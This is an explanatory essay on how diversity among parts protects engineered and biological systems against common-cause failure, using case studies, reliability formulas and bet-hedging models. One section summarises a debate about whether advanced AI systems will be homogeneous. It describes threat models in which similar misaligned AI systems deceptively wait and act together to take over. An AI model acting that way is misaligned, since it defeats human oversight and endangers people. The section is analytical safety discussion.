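# Robustness through diversity in engineered and biological systems

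## Why identical backups fail together

Robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job when some of its parts fail or the conditions around it change. A *part* is any unit the system relies on, such as one engine of a twin-engined aircraft, a program, a trained model, a species, a crop variety, a generator or a bank. A *shock* is an event or change of conditions that can make parts fail, such as a drought in a district of wheat farms. The usual way to make a system robust is to give it spare parts. This works well when accidents strike one part at a time, but badly when a shock defeats every part of the same make.

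The usual remedy for such a shock is to mix parts that differ. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, give the common reasoning that parts that differ somewhat also have somewhat different weaknesses, so a single attack is less likely to threaten all of them. They find the same idea in ecology, portfolio theory and machine learning. In machine learning it takes the form of the *ensemble*, a group of trained models whose outputs are combined into one, as when five image classifiers vote on whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

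*Redundancy* means having more parts than the system needs when all of them work. A hospital has redundancy if it has two generators that can each carry the full load. *Diversity* means differences between parts that do the same job, as when one generator burns diesel and the other natural gas. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the two terms separately. Its *redundancy* (2014) allows the alternative elements to be "identical or diverse". Its *diversity* (2014) covers the use of different means to reach one objective, specifically as a defence against *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail together from one cause. For example, a flood in the hospital basement could disable both generators even though they burn different fuels. The IEC notes in its definition of common-cause failures that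 the potential for them makes redundancy less effective.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside as a "hot" standby, so the computer could switch to it at once if the active unit failed.

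The software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on the earlier Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart of the countdown after a late hold, a feature used once, in 1989. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed within this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and 36.7 seconds after the command for main engine ignition the number exceeded the limit in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer read the active unit's diagnostic output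 as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. Working to a ceiling of 80% on the computer's workload, they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that physical limits or a wide safety margin made protection unnecessary. For horizontal velocity, that judgement was correct on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, so the problem went unnoticed. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 is an example of *distribution shift*, in which a system meets a different mix of cases from the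 one its makers built or tested it on.

The units' response to the error did as much harm as the error itself. Their specification required the processor to stop whenever the software raised an exception, which is a signal that an operation has gone wrong. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed this rule on the programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Stopping a unit makes sense when one of its chips burns out, because the other unit can take over. But a design flaw is present in every copy, so the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". A third identical unit would almost certainly have shut down within the same fraction of a second. The Board recommended that such sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

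### The arithmetic of copies

Why a copy gives no protection against a design flaw is easiest to see in a model that researchers at City University in London use for software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, treat every situation a program might face as one member of a very large set of demands. For the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, a demand is a whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Some demands make the program fail; call the set of them F. A program that has failed on a demand once will fail on it every time, until someone removes the fault. Chance comes in only because nobody can predict which demand will arrive next. If p(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, then

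probability of failure = the sum of p(x) over all x in F.

Two copies of one program have the same F. Any demand that makes the first fail also makes the second fail, so the probability that both fail equals the probability that one does. The second copy adds no protection against a plain error of logic. It still guards against a burnt-out chip, and it may occasionally escape a software fault, since some faults depend on temporary conditions such as what else the computer is running.

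The formula also explains why the new trajectory mattered in the Ariane 5 loss. F was the same on both rockets, but p differed. The flight paths that make the software fail practically never occurred on Ariane 4, while Ariane 5's normal path was one of them. Littlewood and colleagues therefore hold that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. A long record of success in one environment is weak evidence that the program will work in another.

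*Independent failure* is the opposite extreme. One part's failure gives no information about another's, as with two light bulbs in different houses that burn out from age, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose that three units each fail on 1% of occasions, and that the system takes a majority vote, which comes out right as long as two of the three are right. The vote fails if exactly two units fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

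3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03%, or once in 3,400 occasions. Suppose instead that the three units are copies and that the whole 1% comes from a flaw they share. They then fail on the same occasions, so the vote is unanimous but wrong, and the system fails 1% of the time, as often as a single unit would.

| System | Failure rate if units fail independently | Failure rate if units share the flaw |
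|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three must work | 0.03% | 1% |
| Three of five must work | 0.001% | 1% |

Adding more copies improves only the middle column, so the more redundant a system is, the larger the share of its remaining failures that will have a common cause. In a report on common-cause events at American reactors between 1980 and 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that such events can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems. It cited the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, when the reactor lost its main and auxiliary feedwater together.

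### Shared software and shared inputs

Twenty-seven years after Ariane 5, a pair of computers on the ground failed in much the same way. On 28 August 2023 the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained the waypoint code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The software confused the two while searching for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, and produced a route with the exit well before the entry. The primary system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so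 that nothing false could reach the controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. The third line of defence, unlike the first two, was staff who could type in flight plans by hand. This was good enough to keep flights safe, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But it was far too slow to keep flights on schedule, because staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, while the computers handle 700 to 800 at a busy time. A backup that differs from the main system often performs less well.

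Two outages at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, come close to a natural experiment on the value of differences between parts. In late 2025 Cloudflare was partway through replacing its proxy, the program that handles each web request, so an old version and a new one were running side by side. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that Cloudflare sends to its entire network every few minutes. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. The software could accept 200 features, normally used about 60, and now received more than 200. The new proxy answered requests with error pages. The old one kept serving pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots turned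 away many genuine users.

Seventeen days later, the old proxy failed instead. Engineers switched off an internal testing tool, the change spread to the whole fleet within seconds, and it exposed an error that had been in the old code for years. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who account for roughly 28% of the company's web traffic. The new proxy, written in a different language, did not have the error, and Cloudflare (2025) noted that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake.

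The difference between the proxies fully protected one from a bug in the other's code, but when both received a bad file, it only changed the form of the damage. Neither proxy was a backup for the other. Part of Cloudflare's traffic escaped the December failure because it never passed through the faulty code.

A *monoculture* is a population in which nearly every member is the same in the respect that matters for a given shock, as when a region plants a single potato variety that has no resistance to a spreading blight. The members may differ in other respects. Cloudflare's fleet ran two different programs but was still close to a monoculture with respect to the oversized file.

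### Different structures for the same job

Biologists similarly distinguish copies from alternatives. Redundancy, in the narrow biological sense, means more of the same structure. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally popularised the word *degeneracy*, which here does not imply decline, for alternatives in 2001. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* summarises their usage in cells as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output.

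Most animal cells can make ATP, the molecule that powers them, in two ways. One is glycolysis, which splits glucose in the fluid of the cell without using oxygen. The other is oxidative phosphorylation, which takes place in small bodies called mitochondria and depends on oxygen. When oxygen runs short in a sprinter's leg muscles, all the mitochondria slow down, so having twice as many would not help. Glycolysis continues and keeps the muscle working for a while, but it yields only about two molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, while complete oxidation yields around thirty. Brain cells use energy faster than glycolysis can supply it, so they begin to die within minutes of losing oxygen.

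Whitacre and Bender add to the definition the condition that degenerate parts can each do several jobs and share only some of them. This lets a system shift spare capacity between jobs in ways that identical copies can't. Suppose one part can do job X or Y, and another can do Y or Z. If demand for X falls while demand for Z rises, the first part can take over Y and free the second for Z, even though no single part can do both X and Z. In a system of pure copies with the same total abilities, the spare capacity for X could not help meet the demand for Z. Whitacre and Bender compared the two designs in a simulation of genes and proteins. The degenerate systems withstood changes in their environment better, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. The simulation assumed that one gene could combine almost any functions, which real parts seldom can, so it is better evidence that the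 mechanism is possible than that it is common.

### From different parts to different failures

A designer who orders different parts can't assume that the middle column of the table applies, because parts can differ in many ways and still fail on the same cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, trace how a decision to diversify affects failures in software. A manager's decision to use separate teams, languages or algorithms changes how the teams work, which changes the programs they write, which may change the demands on which each program fails. Only the last change provides protection, and the manager controls it only indirectly. Some demands are hard for everybody, so programmers who never speak to one another still tend to make mistakes on the same ones, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found when they tested independently written programs in the 1980s.

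Littlewood and colleagues accepted that adding a second, different version improves reliability in a system where either version can do the job alone. But they doubted that anyone could tell a project manager which differences would be most effective, or whether spending the money on improving a single version would do more good. The same doubts apply to a farmer choosing seed or a regulator overseeing similar banks, who also need to know which differences protect against which shocks and how much those differences cost.

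## Decide what counts as failure and how many parts must work

Before making the parts of a system different from one another, a designer has to decide how many of them the system can lose and still work. A sinking ship with ten radios needs only one to call for help. A dyke with ten sections needs all ten, because a breach in any of them floods the land behind it. Variety among the radios therefore helps the ship, but variety among the dyke's sections can make a flood more likely.

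### How many of ten parts must work

Suppose that each part has a 5% chance of failing in a storm. If the ten share one fate, they all survive or all fail together. The chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails are then both 5%. If they fail independently, the two probabilities move in opposite directions:

all ten fail: 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

at least one fails: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

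On average, half a part fails per storm whether the parts fail together or independently. Independence changes only how the failures cluster across storms. If the parts all fail together, one storm in twenty destroys every part and the other nineteen do no damage. If they fail independently, two storms in five cause failures, usually of a single part.

Most systems lie somewhere between the ship and the dyke. Engineers call a system *k-out-of-n* if it has n parts and works as long as at least k of them do. If parts fail independently with probability p, then

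probability that the system works = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA guide, applies the formula to three parts that each work 90% of the time. The system works 99.9% of the time if one part is enough, 97.2% if it needs two, and 72.9% if it needs all three. Three parts with a shared fate would give 90% in every case. For the ten parts in the storm, the chance of system failure is as follows.

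| Parts that must work | Independent failures | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Six of ten (a majority) | 0.006% | 5% |
| Eight of ten | 1.2% | 5% |
| Nine of ten | 8.6% | 5% |
| All ten | 40% | 5% |

With these numbers, independence helps if the system can lose two parts and hurts if it can lose only one. If no two parts ever failed in the same storm, the dyke would do even worse, flooding in half of all storms.

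The number of parts that must work also determines whether wrongly assuming independence makes an estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* warns that components on one power supply tend to fail together, and that formulas for independent parts then give estimates that are too optimistic. This is true of the radios, but for the dyke the estimate is too pessimistic, because sections that tend to fail together flood the land less often than the formula predicts.

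Some systems have no threshold, and only the average counts. A company that owns ten orchards and sells the combined crop can expect 95% of a full harvest whether the orchards fail together or separately, but the harvest varies more from year to year if they fail together. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 22 percentage points, when they fail together and √(p(1 − p)/n), or 7 points, when they fail independently. An owner who can easily borrow in a bad year has little reason to pay to reduce that variation.

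### Missed emergencies and false shutdowns

A system can also fail in two opposite ways. A device that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high may miss a real emergency, or it may stop the plant for no reason. Engineers who install two devices must choose whether either one can stop the plant alone or both must trigger. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) gives illustrative figures for devices that fail independently.

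| Who can order a shutdown | Chance of missing an emergency | False shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| A single device | 1% | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.013% | 0.02 |
| Both of two together | 2% | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.04% | 0.0003 |

Two devices that always failed together would behave like a single device under any of these rules. So if either device can stop the plant, making the two fail independently cuts missed emergencies about 75-fold but doubles false shutdowns. If both must agree to stop it, independence almost eliminates false shutdowns but doubles missed emergencies. The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error compared with a single device, but it requires two more devices.

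An engineer who counts only one kind of failure will therefore misjudge how much diversity helps. The international standard for safety systems requires a figure for false shutdowns, but Ye (2020) observes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers are often preoccupied with missed emergencies and unfamiliar with the rate of false shutdowns. The harm from a false shutdown depends on the system. A refinery loses revenue, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, whereas Ariane 5 was lost when two healthy units switched themselves off.

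### Majority votes by poor judges

A majority vote can survive the loss of nearly half its members, but whether their independence is an advantage depends on how good the voters are. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers, such as a jury deciding on guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it rests on simple assumptions of competence and independence. Competence here means that each voter is right more than half the time. Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* separates two typical conclusions, that larger groups are more often right than smaller ones and that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

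Both conclusions reverse if each voter is right less than half the time. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

or about 35%. Eleven such voters are right 25% of the time, and 101 of them about 2%. Three voters who always agree stay at 40%, the same as one voter alone. Independence makes the majority a more and more reliable guide to what a typical voter thinks, and here the typical voter is wrong.

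This can happen even when voters have a good overall record. Suppose voters are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones, and half the questions are of each kind. Each voter is then right on 65% of questions. If the votes are independent within each kind of question, a majority of three does slightly better, at 66%, but a majority of eleven does worse, at 62%. A huge group gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, for a score of 50%. Anyone planning to rely on a vote therefore needs to know how the voters do on the hard cases as well as on average.

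### Bet-hedging

A living population is multiplied by a new factor each year, so an average can be misleading in another way. For example, a plant might come in two types. One multiplies by 3 in wet years and by 0.2 in dry years, and the other does the reverse. When wet and dry years alternate, either type alone dwindles, multiplying by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 every two years, even though its average yearly factor is (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6. If each parent's offspring are instead half of each type, the population grows 1.6-fold every year, wet or dry. After ten years, 1,000 plants become about 110,000 with mixed offspring, but only about 78 with a single type.

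The mix helps only if parents divide their offspring between the two types afresh every year, so that a bad year never affects more than half of them. An investor does something similar by resetting a portfolio to equal shares every January. If each type produced only its own kind, each would still shrink by 40% every two years, and so would the total, even with both sown in one field. Long-run growth depends on the *geometric mean* of the yearly factors (the nth root of the product of n factors), which is 0.77 for either type alone and 1.6 for the mix.

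Biologists call this strategy *bet-hedging*. McInerney, in *How Animals Play the Odds*, describes it as trading away the best possible outcome for protection against the worst. The classic model comes from Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, and concerns annual plants whose seeds can either germinate or lie dormant in the soil. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, each of these yields Y new seeds, and a fraction s of the dormant seeds survives the year, then

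growth factor for the year = gY + (1 − g)s

In a hypothetical desert, Y is 10 in half of the years and zero in the rest, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the seeds multiply fivefold in an average year, but the first bad year wipes out the population. If none does, the population shrinks by 20% a year. The best fraction to germinate is about 46%, which lowers the average to 2.7-fold but gives long-run growth of about 47% a year. In general, some dormancy increases long-run growth whenever the harmonic mean of Y (the reciprocal of the average of 1/Y) is lower than s.

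Jeffrey Graham, Myron Smith and Andrew Simons tested Cohen's model in 2014 with the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose spores can also lie dormant. They let lines of the fungus evolve under five regimes that differed in how often a bad "year" came. The share of dormant spores rose or fell until it was roughly proportional to the frequency of bad years, as the model predicts. In the same year Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable applied the idea to long-term records of 12 annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. Delayed germination met their criteria for bet-hedging in every species. But their predictions matched the real germination rates only when the model allowed for crowding, which reduces the benefit of a good year if too many seeds sprout at once.

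Germination in desert annuals also depends on the date and on how much water the seeds receive. A seed that stays dormant in dry soil is responding to information about the year ahead, which is different from bet-hedging. Bet-hedging is useful for the uncertainty that remains after the plant has used such cues.

### When a uniform gamble beats a mix

Mixing makes an average result more likely, which is a drawback if the average is too low to survive on. Suppose a family has ten fields, each with a 50% chance of a good harvest, and needs eight good harvests to get through the winter. If the family plants one variety everywhere, all ten fields succeed or fail together, so it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it plants ten varieties that fail independently, it can expect five good harvests, and its chance of getting eight or more is only 5.5%.

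If three good harvests are enough, the mix becomes the safer choice. The single variety still gives a 50% chance of survival, while the ten varieties now give 94.5%. The contrast sharpens with more fields, because the share of good harvests in a mix gets closer to one half. A mix then almost guarantees survival if the required share is below one half, and failure if it is above.

The case for gambling depends on seven good harvests being no better than none. If the family could buy or borrow the missing food, the mix would be much safer, since it leaves only one chance in 1,024 of no harvest. The gamble is also a poor long-term policy, because a family that repeats it every year has a 3% chance of surviving five winters. It is mainly useful for gaining time to lower the requirement or raise the average.

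### Whether advanced AI systems will be alike

The difference between "all fail" and "at least one fails" matters greatly in a debate about future AI. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger started the debate with a forum post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). He argued that the most advanced AI systems will probably resemble one another, above all in *alignment*, which is how far a system pursues the goals people intended for it.

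The reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer will deploy many copies, and most other organisations will buy access rather than train their own. Competitors that train their own will follow the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once developers use AI to help build the next generation, the new systems are likely to have similar alignment to the old ones. Less cautious developers will eventually be able to afford such a system too, but Hubinger expects the leaders to be far ahead by then.

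If so, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. There may also be no early warning, because similar systems with similar goals could wait and act together. In a varied population, one deceptive system might act too soon and expose the problem while the damage was still small.

Several commenters doubted the premise. One expected the systems to share algorithms but differ in the data used for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job, and wanted people to specify in what respect the systems are homogeneous. The same distinction matters for Cloudflare's two proxies, which ran different code but read the same file. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mainly directs it to a task and leaves its alignment unchanged.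 Another commenter suggested that a competitor might copy the first system's abilities but put less effort into its alignment, which would produce the mixture that Hubinger thought unlikely. The reply was that every developer will want an aligned system, and that copying an existing strategy is the least risky way to get one.

The commenters also argued from history. Rival fighter planes of the Second World War, such as the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero, were all metal monoplanes with propellers, and their differences look minor now. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody knew which would work, and both did. How much variety one finds depends largely on what is compared, since vehicles in general vary much more than fighter planes. If future AI consists of many specialised systems rather than a few general ones, there will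 be more variety, more chances of an early warning, and less need for the first system to be perfect.

Research on current language models partly supports Hubinger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and that a count of providers may therefore overstate the variety among models. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models were. These findings concern shared mistakes,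 however, and two models could give the same wrong answers and still differ in alignment.

Whether similarity is good or bad depends on how many systems must fail to cause a disaster. Suppose that ten developers each have a 5% chance of building a misaligned system. If a single aligned system could hold the others in check, disaster would require all ten to be misaligned, and independent attempts would make that almost impossible. If a single misaligned system could cause a disaster, independent attempts would raise the risk to 40%, from 5% if all ten succeeded or failed together.

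In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He compares a misaligned superintelligence to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its current weapons but is a pariah state today. The damage such an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Barak therefore looks at the balance of computing power between attackers and defenders, which amounts to a majority vote weighted by resources. On that view, independence between systems helps if each is more likely than not to be aligned and none holds most of the power.

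Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much less confident that good systems could stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust even a well-behaved AI with the power it would need. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an attacker who wins in one decisive domain, such as biological weapons, defeats the whole defence. If these arguments are right, the 40% figure is the relevant one, and variety among advanced AI systems is a danger unless the first failure is small enough for people to survive it and correct the other systems.

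## Calculate how far shared failure cancels the benefit

Failures of real parts are usually linked, but only partly. Two pumps may have separate motors but draw water through the same intake, and two programmers may never meet but work from the same specification. To judge how much a second or tenth part helps, a designer needs to measure how strongly the failures are linked. The right measure depends on the system's job. The owner of ten orchards needs to know how much the average harvest varies, while the operator of two backup pumps needs to know the probability that both fail at once.

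### Averages and the effective number

The *correlation* between two quantities, written r, measures how far they move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if a rise in one is no guide to whether the other rises or falls, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose that n parts each have an output with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

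variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent parts r is zero, and this is simply σ²/n. Correlated parts therefore steady the average only as much as a smaller number of independent parts would, and this smaller number is the *effective number*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten parts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent ones. If the ten orchards in the previous section had this correlation, the standard deviation of the combined harvest would be 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for independent orchards and 22 for perfectly correlated ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is about 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3.

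| Correlation | 2 parts | 10 parts | 100 parts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Beyond the first few parts, lowering the correlation usually helps more than adding parts. Going from ten parts to twenty at a correlation of 0.3 raises the effective number from 2.7 to 3.0. Keeping ten parts and lowering the correlation to 0.2 raises it to 3.6, which is more than any number of parts could achieve at 0.3. With a negative correlation, the effective number is larger than the real one. For example, two parts with a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent ones. But large groups can't have strongly negative correlations between every pair, because the variance of the average would fall below zero. For ten parts, the limit is −0.11.

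The effective number applies to the variance of an average, and it can be badly wrong for other purposes. Suppose each of the sinking ship's ten radios fails in 5% of storms. In 30% of storms the radios all work or all fail together, and in the other 70% they fail independently. The correlation between any two radios is then 0.3, so the effective number is again 2.7. If we treat the ten radios as 2.7 independent ones, the chance that all of them fail is 0.05^2.7, or 0.03%. The true chance is 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%, about fifty times higher.

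### Shared causes and the beta factor

For backups, engineers therefore model the shared failures directly. The simplest way is the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that defeat every part in the group. If each part fails with probability Q, then for two parts

probability that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and share a tenth of those failures, they fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108). If all their failures were independent, they would fail together 0.01% of the time.

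Shared causes account for 93% of these double failures, so changes that don't reduce those causes achieve little. Halving each pump's independent failures lowers the total only to 0.102%, and adding a third pump lowers it to 0.100%. Halving β, however, lowers it to 0.06%.

The nuclear industry has led the development of such methods. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more parts, because a shared cause often disables only some of them. The NRC's risk models therefore use *alpha factors*. The factor α_k is the fraction of a group's failure events in which exactly k parts fail.

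Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some of the current values in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, based on American plant data from 2006 to 2020. When at least one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, both fail 1.07% of the time. Each double failure counts as a failure for both pumps, so about 2.1% of an individual pump's failures are shared. That is much less than the tenth assumed above. Even so, two pumps that each failed 1% of the time would fail together 0.03% of the time, three times as often as if their failures were independent.

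The fraction also depends on the cause. If the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature, both pumps fail in 3.47% of the events. An inspector therefore has more reason to worry about the second pump if the first is choked with debris than if it has a worn-out component. The type of part matters too. For strainers, which filter debris from water, the estimate starts from values two to three times higher than the general ones, and for pumps it starts from lower ones. Plant data for the particular part are then added. All these figures rest on a shrinking number of cases. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year in American plants from 1997 to 2001, but about three a year from 2017 to 2020.

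### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A beta factor measures how often parts fail together, but not why. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) offered an explanation for software in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They started from the idea that some cases are harder than others for everyone. If a thousand teams write the same program without any contact, and 100 of the programs fail on a case x, the difficulty of x is 0.1. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program made by a given process fails on case x.

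On any one case, two programs from separate teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

probability that one program fails = mean of θ

probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a case would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability adds the variance in failure probability across cases. A variance can't be negative, so programs written in complete isolation fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every case is equally difficult.

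Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.1. Then

one program fails: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

both fail: 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010009

If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0109² = 0.000119. They fail together 8.4 times as often because both are more likely to fail on hard cases. If the first program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the case is hard, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 1.1% to 9.2%.

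How far shared failure cancels the benefit depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across demands. If programs failed 30% of the time on every demand, they would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. By contrast, in a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of demands never cause a failure and the rest have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. One program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but they do so on 0.37%, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

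These results are averages over all the pairs of programs that a process could produce, so a particular pair may have no failing case in common. The average can help someone decide whether to commission a second program, but someone who already has two programs needs to test them to see which failures they share.

Eckhardt and Lee also applied the model to majority votes. In their main example, about 99% of cases never cause a failure, no case has a difficulty above 0.1, and a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 cases. If programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but with this uneven difficulty it takes seventeen.

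Some failure rates are too low to reach with any number of programs, for the same reason that a huge group of voters gets every misleading question wrong. The floor on the failure rate is the frequency of cases that defeat more than half of the programs the process would produce. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the floor is five failures per million cases. In another, the best number of programs is seven, and a larger group does worse. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) reaches the same condition in a general theory of combining unreliable problem-solvers. Shared causes of error set a floor on a vote's failure rate exactly when they can make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. If no case is that difficult, a majority vote is on average better than a single program.

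Testing changes the difficulty function. In the two-class example, tests that removed every failure on the easy cases would make a single program fail 8% less often, but would reduce joint failures by less than 0.1%. Tests that halved the difficulty of the hard cases would reduce single failures by 46% and joint failures by 75%. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that ideal testing, which finds and repairs faults without adding new ones, never makes any case more difficult but can make the remaining difficulty more uneven. They also expect some kinds of testing to make programs more reliable but less diverse. One example is back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two programs on the same cases and look for disagreements. It can't detect mistakes that make both programs give the same wrong answer, so those mistakes remain.

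### Methods with different hard cases

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model work separately but in the same way, so they all find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

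probability that both fail = mean of (θ_A × θ_B) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that A is the process in the earlier example and that B has the same pattern, 10% hard cases and 90% easy ones, but that its hard cases are different. Each program alone still fails 1.09% of the time. Now 80% of cases are easy for both, and the other 20% are hard for one program and easy for the other:

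both fail: 0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000208

This is less than a fifth of the independent figure and a forty-eighth of the figure for two programs made by method A. The result depends heavily on how much the hard cases overlap.

| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002% | 0.2 times |
| One in ten | 0.012% | Equal |
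| Half | 0.051% | 4.3 times |
| All | 0.100% | 8.4 times |

One in ten of all cases is hard for B, so the two programs are independent when one in ten of A's hard cases is also hard for B. Any further overlap makes them fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The only negative covariance they report comes from an experiment they consider rather contrived, in which errors were deliberately planted.

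A weaker conclusion holds without that assumption. The programs in an AB pair fail together no more often than the average for an AA pair and a BB pair, because the product of two numbers is never greater than the average of their squares. A manager who can't tell which method is better therefore loses nothing, on average, by using both instead of picking one at random for both programs.

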